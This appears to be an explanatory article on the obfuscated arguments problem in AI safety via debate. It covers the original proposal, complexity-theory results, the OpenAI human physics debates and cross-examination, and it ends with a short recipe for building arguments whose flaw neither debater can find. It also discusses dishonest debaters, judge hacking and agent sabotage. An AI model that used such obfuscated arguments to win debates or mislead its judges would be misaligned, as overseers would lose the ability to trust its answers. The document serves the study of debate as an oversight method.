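# The obfuscated arguments problem in AI debate, from human experiments to language models

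## What is AI safety via debate, and what was it supposed to guarantee?

AI safety via debate is a proposed way to train AI systems on questions whose answers no human supervisor can check alone. Two AI systems argue for competing answers, a less able judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei introduced the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose, so that systems that learned to win would learn to tell the truth. When OpenAI researchers later had people debate physics problems, a debater on the wrong side could often build a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong overall, but neither could find the wrong step. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (December 2020). How serious the problem is depends on what debate was supposed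 to guarantee, and under which conditions.

### The supervision problem

Developers shape an AI system's behaviour partly through reward. A person rates the system's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. This works as long as the rater can tell good outputs from bad. Irving and colleagues describe tasks of increasing difficulty. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image, for the system to imitate. Other tasks, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, are too hard for a person to perform, but a person can recognise when they are done well. With still harder tasks, a person cannot tell whether an answer is right even after reading it and its explanation, because any flaw is too subtle to notice.

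The reward then starts to encourage the wrong behaviour. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare this to hiring a physicist and basing the pay on how good the answers look to a layperson, which encourages lazy and incorrect answers. They also cite an agent in a three-dimensional simulator that learned incorrect behaviour that looked correct in the two-dimensional video clip shown to the human evaluator.

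Debate adds a second system to point out the flaw. Its objection may also be flawed, so the first system can reply, and the exchange continues until it reaches something the judge can decide.

### The game, turn by turn

Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, and may simply be told to reward whoever said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Neither side benefits from letting the other's mistakes pass.

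Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which is warmer, and a judge who stopped there would side with him. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The judge can check that claim directly, and if Alice cannot rebut it, she concedes. By then the judge has had reason to switch sides twice, so a debate should continue until one debater has no further answer, even if the judge already feels sure.

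The debaters left out nearly everything they could have said, including Bali's beaches, the mild Alaskan summer, and the merits of Hawaii. All the possible points, the replies to them, and the replies to those replies form an *argument tree*. The claim at the top rests on subclaims, which rest on further subclaims, and the branches end in *leaves*, statements the judge can check. *Recursion* means continuing the debate on one chosen subclaim without checking the others.

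In the original proposal, neither debater has to lie, and both may give the same answer. Experimenters usually assign the sides in advance, so that an *honest debater* defends the correct answer and a *dishonest debater* defends an incorrect one. If the honest debater beats every liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a system trained to optimal play would be honest. The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treated whether this holds in a particular setting as a question for experiments.

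### One path in place of the whole tree

Barnes and colleagues illustrate recursion with the question of how many prime numbers there are up to 20. The dishonest debater claims there are nine, one too many, with five up to 10 and four above it. The second count is correct, so the honest debater objects to the first. The dishonest debater then has to split the five, say into three primes up to 5 and two from 6 to 10. The honest debater objects to the claim of two, which is false. The judge checks the numbers from 6 to 10, finds that only 7 is prime, and rejects the claim of nine primes.

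The judge can settle the top claim by checking one leaf because, if two partial counts add up to a wrong total, at least one of them is wrong. An honest debater who picks a wrong part each time must reach a wrong leaf, where the judge can see the error. A dishonest debater defending a false claim therefore does not win, a property called *soundness*. If the total is right, the honest debater can support it with correct partial counts, and the leaf will be correct whichever ones the opponent attacks. This means an honest debater defending a true claim can win, which is called *completeness*.

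Debate saves the judge more work as the question gets larger. Irving and colleagues describe the same game for all primes of up to *n* binary digits. When *n* is 30, there are about a billion numbers to test, but each round halves the range, so about thirty rounds narrow it to a single number. The judge adds and subtracts along the way and tests only that number for primality.

This depends on the honest debater choosing the right branch. If the debater knows the total is wrong but cannot tell which half contains the error, a random choice will be right half the time. When only one number in a billion is wrong, thirty random choices find it in about one debate in a billion. In the rest, the judge checks a correct number and rewards the liar. Barnes and colleagues therefore list, as a key requirement, that the honest debater can focus on the part of the argument that contains the flaw. Knowing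 that a flaw exists is not enough, because under their rules a claim stands unless the opponent can show what is wrong with it.

### The complexity analogy

Irving and colleagues made the idea precise using complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm, *H*, that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Complexity theorists usually treat polynomial time as feasible and exponential time, which may double with every added symbol, as infeasible. Five classes of yes-or-no questions matter here.

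| Class | Questions it contains | Counterpart in supervision |
|---|---|---|
| P | An algorithm answers them in polynomial time | The judge knows the answer and the system imitates it |
| NP | Every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time | The judge cannot find the answer but can check one |
| MA | As NP, except that the checker may toss coins and may err with small probability | Debate between debaters limited to polynomial time |
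| PSPACE | An algorithm answers them with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Debate between debaters with unlimited computation |
| NEXP | Every "yes" has a proof, but the proof and the time to check it may be exponentially long | Debate with unlimited computation and cross-examination |

Each class in the table contains the ones above it. Most complexity theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

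Each statement added to a debate moves it up one level of the polynomial hierarchy. With no debaters, the judge computes *H(q)* for a question *q*, which covers the problems in P. If Alice supplies one statement *x*, the answer is "yes" when some *x* makes *H(q, x)* true, which gives NP. If Bob can then respond with *y*, Alice wins only if she has an *x* for which the judge accepts whatever *y* Bob chooses, written ∃*x* ∀*y* *H(q, x, y)*. Each further turn adds another ∃ ("there exists") or ∀ ("for all"). If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, these formulas cover exactly PSPACE.

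One direction of that equivalence holds because, by a textbook theorem, any PSPACE problem can be written as such an alternating formula, so some polynomial-time judge exists under which optimal play solves it. In the other direction, plain debate can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because an algorithm with enough memory for one transcript could work out the winner by trying every line of play in turn and reusing the same memory. Barnes and colleagues raised this limit to NEXP with *cross-examination*, in which a debater asks a copy of the opponent, saved when the opponent made a statement, what that statement meant.

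*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge can decide a debate after reading very little of it. One debater writes out every intermediate value of a computation, and the other names a single step that does not follow. The judge reads the location of that step, the value there and the two values it depends on. For a computation with *s* steps, this comes to log₂ *s* + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps. The paper proves that reading a logarithmic number of bits is enough for every problem that debate can efficiently decide.

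These theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues wrote that the only limit in their model was the supervision signal. In the prime-counting game, the judge has little to do, but an honest Alice must open with the exact number of primes below 2ⁿ, and the best algorithm they knew of takes about 2 to the power *n*/2 steps. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, identify the same assumption as a limit on the original framework, because its honest strategy must be able to simulate an exponential number of steps. According to Barnes and Christiano, if debaters are confined to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA. In the 2018 proposal, Irving and colleagues did call the complexity results "analogies only", and they did not expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE. They took the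 results as a sign that the judge's weakness need not be the bottleneck.

Unlike a human judge, *H* also never misjudges a leaf, and it has to accept large claims on trust until an opponent refutes them. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay on the foundations of the method, calls accepting claims this way strange behaviour to expect of a person. The essay argues that if the judge instead weighs each claim on its merits, debate can solve only problems in NP, and the extra rounds root out dishonesty without adding computational power.

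The 2018 machine experiment gave the debaters nearly the power that the theorem assumes. Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise digits from six randomly chosen pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time. Two debaters saw the full image, committed to different digits and took turns revealing pixels, six in all. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the judge alone was right 48.2% of the time, and the honest debater won 85.2%. When the liar did not have to name a digit in advance, the honest debater won only 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The debaters chose each move by search, with 10,000 simulated continuations and direct access to the judge's network. The honest debater had a clear advantage, but the game was only a few moves long, the players could explore it thoroughly,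 and no one had to find an error in an argument too large to search.

### Factored cognition

A theorem about *H* leaves open whether human knowledge breaks down into steps that a person can check. The *factored cognition hypothesis* is that every answer worth trusting has an argument, possibly an enormous one, whose individual steps a human can follow. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) links the term to the research organisation Ought, which used it to describe a person splitting a hard task into manageable subtasks. Barnes and Christiano held a weaker version, that a substantial share of what a model knows has such an argument. They added that the argument need not resemble how the model reached its answer.

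In a comment on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah distinguished a strong and a weak form of the hypothesis. In the strong form, a human can break down any question unaided and combine the answers to the parts. Iterated amplification, a related proposal in which a model learns to imitate a person who consults copies of the model on subquestions, needs this form. In the weak form, a suitable tree of subquestions exists and a human can verify each step of it, but may not be able to find it. Debate needs only the weak form, but it also assumes that the debaters are powerful enough to find the whole tree.

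A judge can check a step without fully understanding it. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long that comes down to whether a certain "free functor" is unique. Both debaters accept that it is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique, and that left adjoints are unique. A judge who knows no category theory can still see that the free functor must then be unique. Irving and colleagues expected the example to leave readers uneasy, and asked whether a debater might slip in a statement that looks logical but hides a flaw the opponent fails to point out.

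Some knowledge may have no usable tree. In an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Barnes gave the example of a model that relies on a rule of thumb because it worked on all the data the model has seen. Checking that claim in a debate would require going back through the data every time the rule came up.

### A method of training

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a source of reward during training. The two debaters are copies of one model, which keeps them equally strong, and the model improves by playing against itself, as Go and chess programs do. To save human time, a second model can learn to predict the human judge's verdicts and replace the judge in most debates. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate, because the threat of a capable opponent during training is supposed to have made it answer honestly by habit.

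A single transcript is therefore weak evidence. Barnes told Filan that a win supports the winning answer only if we assume the loser played reasonably and raised the relevant criticisms. Training is supposed to ensure this, but it might not. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest and, without practice, lose the skill of exposing lies, so the first to lie again wins. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the proposal, acknowledged that there was no theoretical guarantee that self-play would lead to optimal play or correct statements.

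Training remained central in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025), a plan from the UK AI Security Institute for arguing that an AI research agent will not sabotage its developer's work. Two of the argument's four claims are that the agent has become good at the debate game and that being good at it implies being mostly honest. Obfuscated arguments threaten the second claim because an agent could use them to do well at debate while defending something false.

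Many later studies don't train the debaters. Researchers prompt an existing language model to argue each side, give the transcript to a weaker model or a person, and count how often this judge picks the correct answer. These studies can show whether transcripts help a judge, but they are much weaker evidence of how debaters would behave after long training to win. Such training might teach debaters dishonest strategies that don't appear in these transcripts.

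## What happened when people debated physics problems, and what did cross-examination fix?

A group at OpenAI tested the central claim of debate, that lies are harder to defend than to refute. Barnes and colleagues describe the work from late 2019, and Barnes and Christiano describe the work that followed in 2020. People who knew physics debated, standing in for capable AI systems, and people who knew less judged. Debaters defending wrong answers soon found ways to hide the mistakes from the judge, and the researchers wrote a new rule to counter each tactic. Barnes told Filan she was most pleased with the cross-examination rule, which lets a debater question a saved copy of the opponent.

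### Who debated and who judged

In the first debates, debaters took turns writing free-text statements of up to 350 characters. The researchers planned to show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They would compare the workers' accuracy with accuracy on the question alone and with accuracy after reading a single explanation, which might argue for the right answer or a wrong one. The single-explanation baseline resembles what later studies call *consultancy*, in which one model argues to the judge without an opponent.

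The workers hurried through the tasks, so the team turned to better judges who could interact with the debaters. Debates were still unreliable even when very smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Barnes and colleagues then replaced the statistical comparison with a target. Judges should pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate, and everyone involved should feel that the dishonest side is at a fundamental disadvantage. The team now mostly debated among themselves. They looked for a failure they could describe clearly, wrote a rule against it and debated again. Once a set of rules worked reliably, they planned to try to break them with harder questions and perhaps a bounty.

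Their questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful understanding and little mathematics. One asks how the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because a floating object pushes aside its own weight in water and the air weighs almost nothing. The team had also tried questions about a text that the debaters could read in full, while the judge saw only quotations from it. They preferred physics because the judge has to reason with unfamiliar and confusing concepts, which they thought debate would have to handle.

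A suitable question had to be too hard for attentive judges but not for the debaters, and it could not have a single decisive argument. The debaters also had to understand why the answer was right. A question about slinkies, the coiled spring toys, failed for this reason. Videos show what a slinky does, but nobody on the team could easily find a convincing explanation of why. Other questions failed when someone building the dishonest case noticed that the wording left room for a different answer. In the 2020 debates, a "question-definer" with a judge's level of physics answered queries about the wording without seeing the debate or the solution.

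Judges recruited online in 2020 at first gave poor verdicts, partly because they were inattentive or reasoned badly. Barnes and Christiano wrote five critical-reasoning questions to screen candidates, and also gave them a physics quiz much easier than the debate problems. They accepted people who answered all five questions correctly and got at least one quiz problem wrong, because these people could follow an argument but were unlikely to know the answer already.

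### Forcing the debate towards the flaw

In free-text debates, a dishonest debater could simply avoid the question. In one debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice froze unevenly, so that its density varied. To stall, the dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and then asked a new question. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had dealt with. A dishonest debater could also be the first to propose a way of dividing up the problem, choosing a misleading one and filling it with true statements. The honest debater was then left attacking the opponent's framework.

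Barnes and colleagues replaced free text with rounds. Both debaters write at the same time, each giving two to four claims to support their position. The position and claims together must fit in 250 characters. Each debater then lists objections to the opponent's argument, and the opponent concedes or challenges each one. A challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. When the debaters reach a depth limit, or no challenged objection remains, the judge decides the last round, and that verdict settles the whole debate.

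The judge was told to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads, so the judge only has to catch one side in a lie and can accept whatever both sides agree on. The researchers worried that a judge who rewards only perfect honesty would give a model in training no reason to become slightly more honest. A commenter on their post replied that when both debaters lie, the one who lies more often will usually be caught first. That would give the model some reason to lie less, provided judges reward debaters for exposing lies on minor points.

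Someone also has to choose which objection to pursue. Barnes told Filan that the judge can't do this, because a listener who hears two physicists accuse each other of a mistake can only guess which accusation is real, whereas the physicists know. In 2019 the team let the dishonest debater choose, to test the rules under the worst conditions. Picking a debater at random to make each choice caused a different problem, because a dishonest debater could return to the same question whenever they were picked, and the debate might never reach anything the judge could decide.

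Barnes and Christiano addressed this looping with *recursion payments*. A debater who wants to choose the next branch gives up a small part of their score. If neither debater is willing, the debate ends, and if both are, one is chosen at random. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can give up score several times, reach the mistake, and make up the loss by winning. A dishonest debater attacking a sound argument loses score each time without finding a mistake. Barnes told Filan that the payments were needed because a dishonest debater could otherwise steer into a pointless question and force a draw. She considered a forced draw as bad as a dishonest win, since nobody can use a method whose debates always end in draws.

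A dishonest debater can also mislead by making only true statements that do not support the answer, which leaves the honest debater no false claim to pursue. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a *meta-debate* question to every argument: given the questions and answers in this round, which answer is better? The honest debater can recurse into that question and explain why the true statements do not support the conclusion. The researchers also stopped asking whether claims were true, because people disagree about how to classify sentences such as "The King of France is bald". Instead, judges chose the better of two answers to a question.

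Such a rule rewards overconfidence about uncertain claims. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest debater says 99.99%. In 98 cases out of 100, the claim is true and the dishonest estimate looks better. Barnes and Christiano's remedy is a *proper scoring rule*, under which debaters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. They would train debaters to maximise this score instead of the number of wins. If the score is the natural logarithm of the probability a debater gave to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points on the honest one each time the claim is true and loses about 5.3 each time it is false. Over 100 such claims, the dishonest debater falls about 8.6 points behind.

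A debater may also know something about two claims together that separate probabilities can't express. A dishonest debater might argue that A and B are both true and together rule out the honest answer. The honest debater has other good reasons to trust that answer, so A and B can't both be true, but may have no idea which one is false. If the honest debater gives each a probability of 50%, a judge who treats them as independent will conclude that there is a one-in-four chance both are true. Under Barnes and Christiano's rule, debaters answer each question assuming that the question's author gave correct answers earlier. The honest debater can then give A a probability of 50% and, assuming A is true, give B a probability of 0%.

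### Cross-examination

Recursion made the old trick of using ambiguous claims more dangerous, because the judge decides a small piece of an argument without most of what surrounded it, and 250 characters leave little room to define an unfamiliar concept. A dishonest debater can argue that an ambiguous claim, X, is true and that X implies their answer. On a weak reading, X is true but does not imply the answer, and on a strong reading, it would imply the answer but is false. If the opponent attacks X, the debater claims to have meant the weak reading, and if the opponent attacks the inference, the strong one. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the *motte-and-bailey fallacy*, in which someone advances a bold position and retreats to a safer one under attack.

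The trick appeared in a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble in it. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills over the side of the tub. When challenged, the debater used whichever meaning of "the iceberg" suited the part of the argument under attack. If the term means only the ice, its displacement does increase, because more of the ice is now under water. But the air no longer takes up space below the waterline, so the total stays the same and nothing spills. If the term means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill, but the displacement doesn't increase.

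An honest debater could ask for clarification before choosing what to attack, or explain to the judge that the word has different meanings in the two parts of the argument. Both use up limited text, and the explanation is hard to follow. Barnes and colleagues found that it did not work reliably, even though displacement is a fairly simple idea, and they expected it to work less well in harder subjects.

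Barnes first wanted the debaters to commit themselves by writing down in advance every claim they might need. She told Filan that this was hopeless, because an opponent can ask about endless things that nobody thought to write down. Christiano mentioned the difficulty to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss suggested putting the question to a version of the debater that lacks the later knowledge. A commenter on the 2020 post proposed something close to Barnes's first idea, in which each side would write out a detailed argument that the other could quote. The reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write down in full.

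Under the cross-examination rule, the system saves a copy of a debater at the moment they finish writing a statement. At any later point, the opponent can ask that copy a question, with the question and the reply each limited to 200 characters. The copy knows what the debater meant but not which branch the debate has followed since, so it cannot adapt its answer. The judge does not see the questioning. A debater may ask fresh copies the same question a moderate number of times, perhaps ten, and show the judge whichever answer they choose.

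In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask the copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice and air below the waterline or only to the ice. Barnes and colleagues go through the possible replies:

- The copy usually says "only the ice". The honest debater attacks the inference, since more ice under the water does not mean that the total displacement has risen.
- The copy usually says "the ice and the air". The honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air does not sink. It escapes.
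- The copy refuses to choose, or rejects both options. The honest debater rephrases the question and, if that fails, quotes the refusal to show the judge that the opponent is being evasive.

If different copies give different answers, the honest debater can quote two that conflict. A dishonest debater therefore either commits to one meaning in advance, which exposes the false part of the argument, or contradicts themselves. The same happens in the prime-counting debate from the original rules, where the dishonest debater claims three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" excludes 5, the second count is false, because only 7 qualifies. If it includes 5, both counts may be right, but the argument counts 5 twice, and the honest debater can attack the addition.

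This reasoning is weakest on evasion. Barnes and colleagues argue that a debater who gives a non-committal answer about a claim can't later rely on that claim, because the opponent will quote the answer. They acknowledge that some mix of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat the rule. Letting the opponent choose among several answers could also hurt an honest debater whose answers vary by chance, since the opponent could present the variation as a contradiction.

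The argument also requires the honest debater to predict what the copy will say before choosing a branch. Barnes and colleagues justified this by making the two debaters copies of each other, so that each knows everything the other knows. A commenter objected that identical players given different puzzles would each work on their own puzzle and not know what the other had worked out. The reply was that the debaters would share their internal computations as well as their trained parameters, in effect making them one model consulted twice, and that this detail was less uncertain than whether the whole approach would work.

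### Doing without a copy

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the human debates needed substitutes, the first of which was *backtracking*. The debaters told each other as much as possible about what they meant. If one gave a cross-examination answer that the other had not expected, the debate returned to the point where the disputed statement first appeared. Whoever had made the statement confirmed its meaning, and the other debater could then make different moves. If a debate ended without backtracking, each side had correctly predicted every answer it wanted to use, so the result was the same as if the answers had been committed to in advance. Backtracking requires good faith, because a losing debater could send the debate back again and again.

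The second substitute uses teams of two. In the 2019 version, one member of each team leaves the room while the others debate and write notes on what they mean. A debater who suspects the opponent has changed the meaning of a statement can issue a challenge. The opponent's teammate then comes in, reads the debate and notes up to that statement, and answers the same question as the opponent. The challenger's teammate sees both answers and guesses which came from the newcomer. If the guess is right, the challenger wins. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this when they published it, and commenters soon found a loophole. A blind guess succeeds half the time, so a dishonest team should issue a challenge as soon as its chance of persuading the judge falls below 50%.

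One commenter suggested a stricter test, in which the challenger asks a yes-or-no question and wins outright if the two teammates disagree, but noted that a sufficiently obscure question could split an honest team. Another pointed out that a dishonest team could agree to always say "yes". The first replied that the challenger could then word the question so that "yes" helped the challenger's case. By December 2020 the team version had become simpler. The teammate, who has read the debate only up to the original statement, answers the cross-examination questions directly, which gives debaters a reason to leave clear notes.

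### From PSPACE to NEXP

Cross-examination raises the theoretical limit on debate from PSPACE to NEXP by removing the requirement that everything in dispute fit into a transcript the judge can read. Barnes and colleagues illustrate this limitation of plain debate with a computation that runs for about 2ⁿ steps. Its *state*, the full contents of the machine's memory at one moment, is longer than the entire transcript. The dishonest debater describes the start, the midpoint and a false final state, so at least one half of the computation must contain a wrong step. If states were short, the dishonest debater would have to give the midpoint exactly, and the honest debater could see which half was wrong. Because states are long, the dishonest debater can give only a vague description of the midpoint, which fits many exact states.

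In the first round, the honest debater can still find the wrong half. The midpoint that actually follows from the start differs in at least one bit from any midpoint that would lead to the false ending, so asking for that bit reveals which half to challenge. After another round or two, the start and end of the disputed stretch are only vaguely described, and an exponential number of exact states may fit each description. The honest debater can then no longer find the wrong half with any reasonable number of questions.

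A copy of the dishonest debater saved at the start of the game prevents this. Suppose the copy gives one particular answer more than half the time when asked for any bit of the state at any moment. Those answers define a complete table of states, which is far too large to write down but commits the dishonest debater as firmly as if they had written it. The honest debater finds a wrong step in the table and narrows the dispute to it by halving the disputed stretch about *n* times. The judge then checks that single step, which involves only a few bits. If the dishonest debater reports the bits as they appear in the table, the step is visibly wrong. If they change one, the honest debater asks the saved copy for that bit several times and quotes an answer that contradicts the changed bit.

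The table can contain a proof as well as a computation. This is how debate reaches NEXP, where the proof of a "yes" may be exponentially long. The debater defending "yes" never writes the proof out, but must answer questions about it consistently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use "cross-examination" for a different game, which involves writing out a computation and naming one wrong step, and needs no saved copy. *Prover-estimator debate*, a later protocol designed to avoid obfuscated arguments, dropped direct counterarguments. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists cross-examination among the features that researchers might restore to it.

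People disputed from the beginning how far the theory applies to real systems. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) ranks methods of supervision by the problems they can "access" and places debate with cross-examination above plain debate. A method accesses a class if a judge limited to polynomial time has some strategy under which any optimal model answers every problem in the class correctly. The judge doesn't have to be able to check the answers. In the comments, one reader argued that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, so nobody can build the optimal players in the proofs, and the proofs don't settle whether any real trained model is safe. Another replied that the classes are only an analogy, since people can solve tiny instances of hard problems but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, which is easy in the theory's terms. This reader still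 thought it useful to know what happens at the optimum, just as engineers trust a learning algorithm more if it has been proved to reach the best policy given unlimited data and computing power.

Barnes sided partly with the first reader. She told Filan that developers clearly cannot assume their models will solve arbitrary problems in NEXP, and that the assumption of unlimited debaters had come to worry her more. In 2019, she and her colleagues had raised a separate doubt about cross-examination, which rewards a debater for being unpredictable to its opponent while agreeing with its own copies. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other and teammates must make the same move without any private signal. They suspected that this game has no equilibrium (a set of strategies that neither side would want to change), in which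 case training might never settle.

### What kind of evidence this is

Neither write-up contains a table of win rates. Barnes and colleagues set the 90% target but gave no figure for how close any set of rules came to it. Their evidence for cross-examination is that it "seems to help in practice" and looked promising in several examples. Barnes and Christiano matched each problem with its solution but didn't count debates won before and after each solution was adopted. Barnes told Filan that "experiments is a slightly strong word" for her work, in which she had people pretend to be models, saw what happened when they played to win, and changed the rules.

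The evidence that the rules failed is stronger than the evidence that the fixes worked. One debate in which a dishonest debater gets away with an ambiguous word is enough to show that the rules allow it. Showing that a new rule stops the trick would take many debates against people determined to get around it, and Barnes and colleagues had postponed that testing until they had rules that worked. Several debaters also helped to think through the problems, and in one debate Barnes played both sides. All the questions with known results came from one kind of problem, with a clear answer and an explanation the debaters understood.

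Experiments with human debaters also could not show what long training would do to a model. A commenter on the first write-up worried that training would produce systems good at convincing people, whether or not what they said was true. Winning through presentation or the judge's biases is also called *judge hacking*. Another commenter shared the worry but thought only experiments with many judges could settle it, and added that a small group of people who judge well would be enough. Barnes suggested to Filan that developers could ban suspicious styles of argument, employ monitors to watch for them, and stop short of optimising for the most persuasive argument possible, but she was not confident that this would be enough.

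She also said that testers' failure to break a set of rules should not be the only reason to trust it, and that there should be an argument that the rules exclude a whole class of dishonest strategies. Cross-examination has such an argument, but that argument assumes the honest debater can find the mistake once the opponent has committed to every detail. Barnes and colleagues already knew in 2019 that this assumption could fail, because some arguments were so long or confusing that neither debater could find the mistake, and the dishonest side's case stood.

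## What is an obfuscated argument, and how is one built?

The debate in which Barnes played both sides was about which of two water pipes squirts farther. According to Barnes and colleagues, she believed that if the water loses no energy, for instance to friction, both pipes must squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. Any correct argument for a different answer therefore has to rely on energy loss. For the dishonest side she used Bernoulli's principle, which assumes no energy loss and implies that a fluid flowing at a constant height has lower pressure where it flows faster. Applied to the pipes, this seemed to show that one had higher pressure and would therefore squirt farther. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure that the argument was wrong, but she could not find the mistake, even though she had made the argument herself.

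A judge might have preferred the perpetual motion argument because it was simpler, but the team did not want to rely on that. Debate was supposed to let a judge decide one small claim, and here the judge would have had to compare two whole arguments. By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano thought a debater could build an argument like this for every physics question they were studying, and they defined this kind of argument.

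### The definition

An argument is obfuscated, in their sense, when both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong and three further conditions hold:

- A small number of flawed steps makes the argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that the debaters are unlikely to find a flaw by working through it in any simple way.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are, so the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

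The fourth condition is that an honest debater who makes a long, correct argument cannot convince the judge that the opponent would have found any mistake in it. A judge who was convinced of this could accept the argument once the opponent had found nothing wrong. The honest debater may fail to convince the judge because the claim about the opponent is false, because they don't know whether it is true, or because they know it from an intuition formed over many examples, which is hard to turn into an argument.

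Later authors describe the problem more briefly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reduces it to a claim with one false subclaim, where the opponent can do no better than guess which subclaim is false. Buhl defines it as a flaw that is computationally intractable for both debaters to find, meaning that neither could find it with any feasible amount of computation. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues add that the dishonest debater needs little computation to break an easy question into hard subclaims, but the honest debater can win only by solving an intractable problem.

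These later definitions are stricter than the 2020 one, which requires only that neither debater knows where the flaw is. Given standard assumptions about which problems are hard, it is possible to show that a flaw in a mathematical example is intractable to find, but nobody has shown this for an argument about icebergs.

### The honest argument that looks the same

Some honest arguments fit almost the same description. Both debaters know that the conclusion is right, but the argument is long and *conjunctive*, meaning that it depends on many steps all being correct. A few mistakes could invalidate it, and nobody could find them by searching at random. The dishonest debater claims that the argument contains enough mistakes to fail, but says they can't tell where.

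Either way, the judge sees a complicated argument. One debater thinks a flaw is unlikely enough that the argument can be trusted, and the other disagrees. Checking a few steps hardly helps, because those steps will always be correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one. Debate loses soundness if the judge accepts such arguments, since the judge will then accept some false conclusions, and it loses completeness if the judge rejects them, along with some true conclusions.

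Some years before Barnes and Christiano's work, Irving and others had pointed out that playing a debate perfectly can require infeasible computation. Barnes and Christiano observed that in human debates in ordinary language, a dishonest debater could often create this situation, and the result was hard to tell from honest play. Earlier writers had seen a difficulty with certain questions, but their observation suggested a general dishonest strategy.

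### RSA-2048

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number with 2,048 binary digits that is the product of two very large primes. Finding those primes is extremely hard. The debaters argue about whether the number has any prime factors other than itself.

The honest debater runs a primality test, a fast procedure that can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. To show that the test is reliable, the honest debater gives a proof in two steps: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test is always right when it identifies a number as composite. The dishonest debater picks a number X and makes two claims:

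1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

Together, the two claims imply that the number has no prime factors. The dishonest debater chooses X so that the claims seem about equally likely.

The honest debater can reply only that at least one of the claims must be false. To name the false one, they would need to know on which side of X a factor lies, and anyone who could reliably tell that could find the factor by halving the range about two thousand times. The dishonest debater can likewise reply that one of the steps in the honest proof is wrong, but that they don't know which. If the debaters keep expanding both arguments, they reach statements that one of them calls correct and the other calls very probably correct. These statements are all true in the honest argument, and they are also true in the dishonest one except in the rare case where the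 debate arrives at a factor.

The only reliable way to tell the two arguments apart is to check enough steps of the honest one. Anyone able to check that many steps would not need a debate, because both sides could write out their full proofs and a model trained to imitate a human checker could look for mistakes.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) restates the example with many intervals in place of two. The dishonest debater divides all the possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a prime factor. Because the number is a product of two primes, at most two of these claims are false. The dishonest debater can write the list without knowing the factors, but the opponent has to check interval after interval. There is a fast way to answer the original question of whether the number is prime, but no known fast way to tell whether a given interval contains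 a prime factor.

Barnes and Christiano did not believe that this example would defeat a real debate, because the two arguments look very different. The honest debater could explain that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number. If nobody has found a mistake in the proof, there probably isn't one, but nobody would expect to find the factors even though they exist. A judge could learn to reject arguments like the dishonest one. Barnes gave the same reason to Filan (2021), adding that the proof would not be very long. A commenter on the 2020 post asked why the judge could not check every step of the proof.

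The example therefore shows how an argument can hide an error, but a judge would have good reason to distrust that argument. Barnes and Christiano thought that practical cases could be harder to distinguish, and noted that mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years. Barnes told Filan that an obfuscated argument doesn't need cryptography. A debater can make a series of confusing claims about physics and support each with more claims, until there must be a mistake somewhere but nobody can find it.

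### The recipe

The method for building these arguments works whether or not the debater knows the right answer:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Pick a related subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure the subclaim has enough substance that, if it is false and the judge accepts it anyway, you can use it to support your answer.
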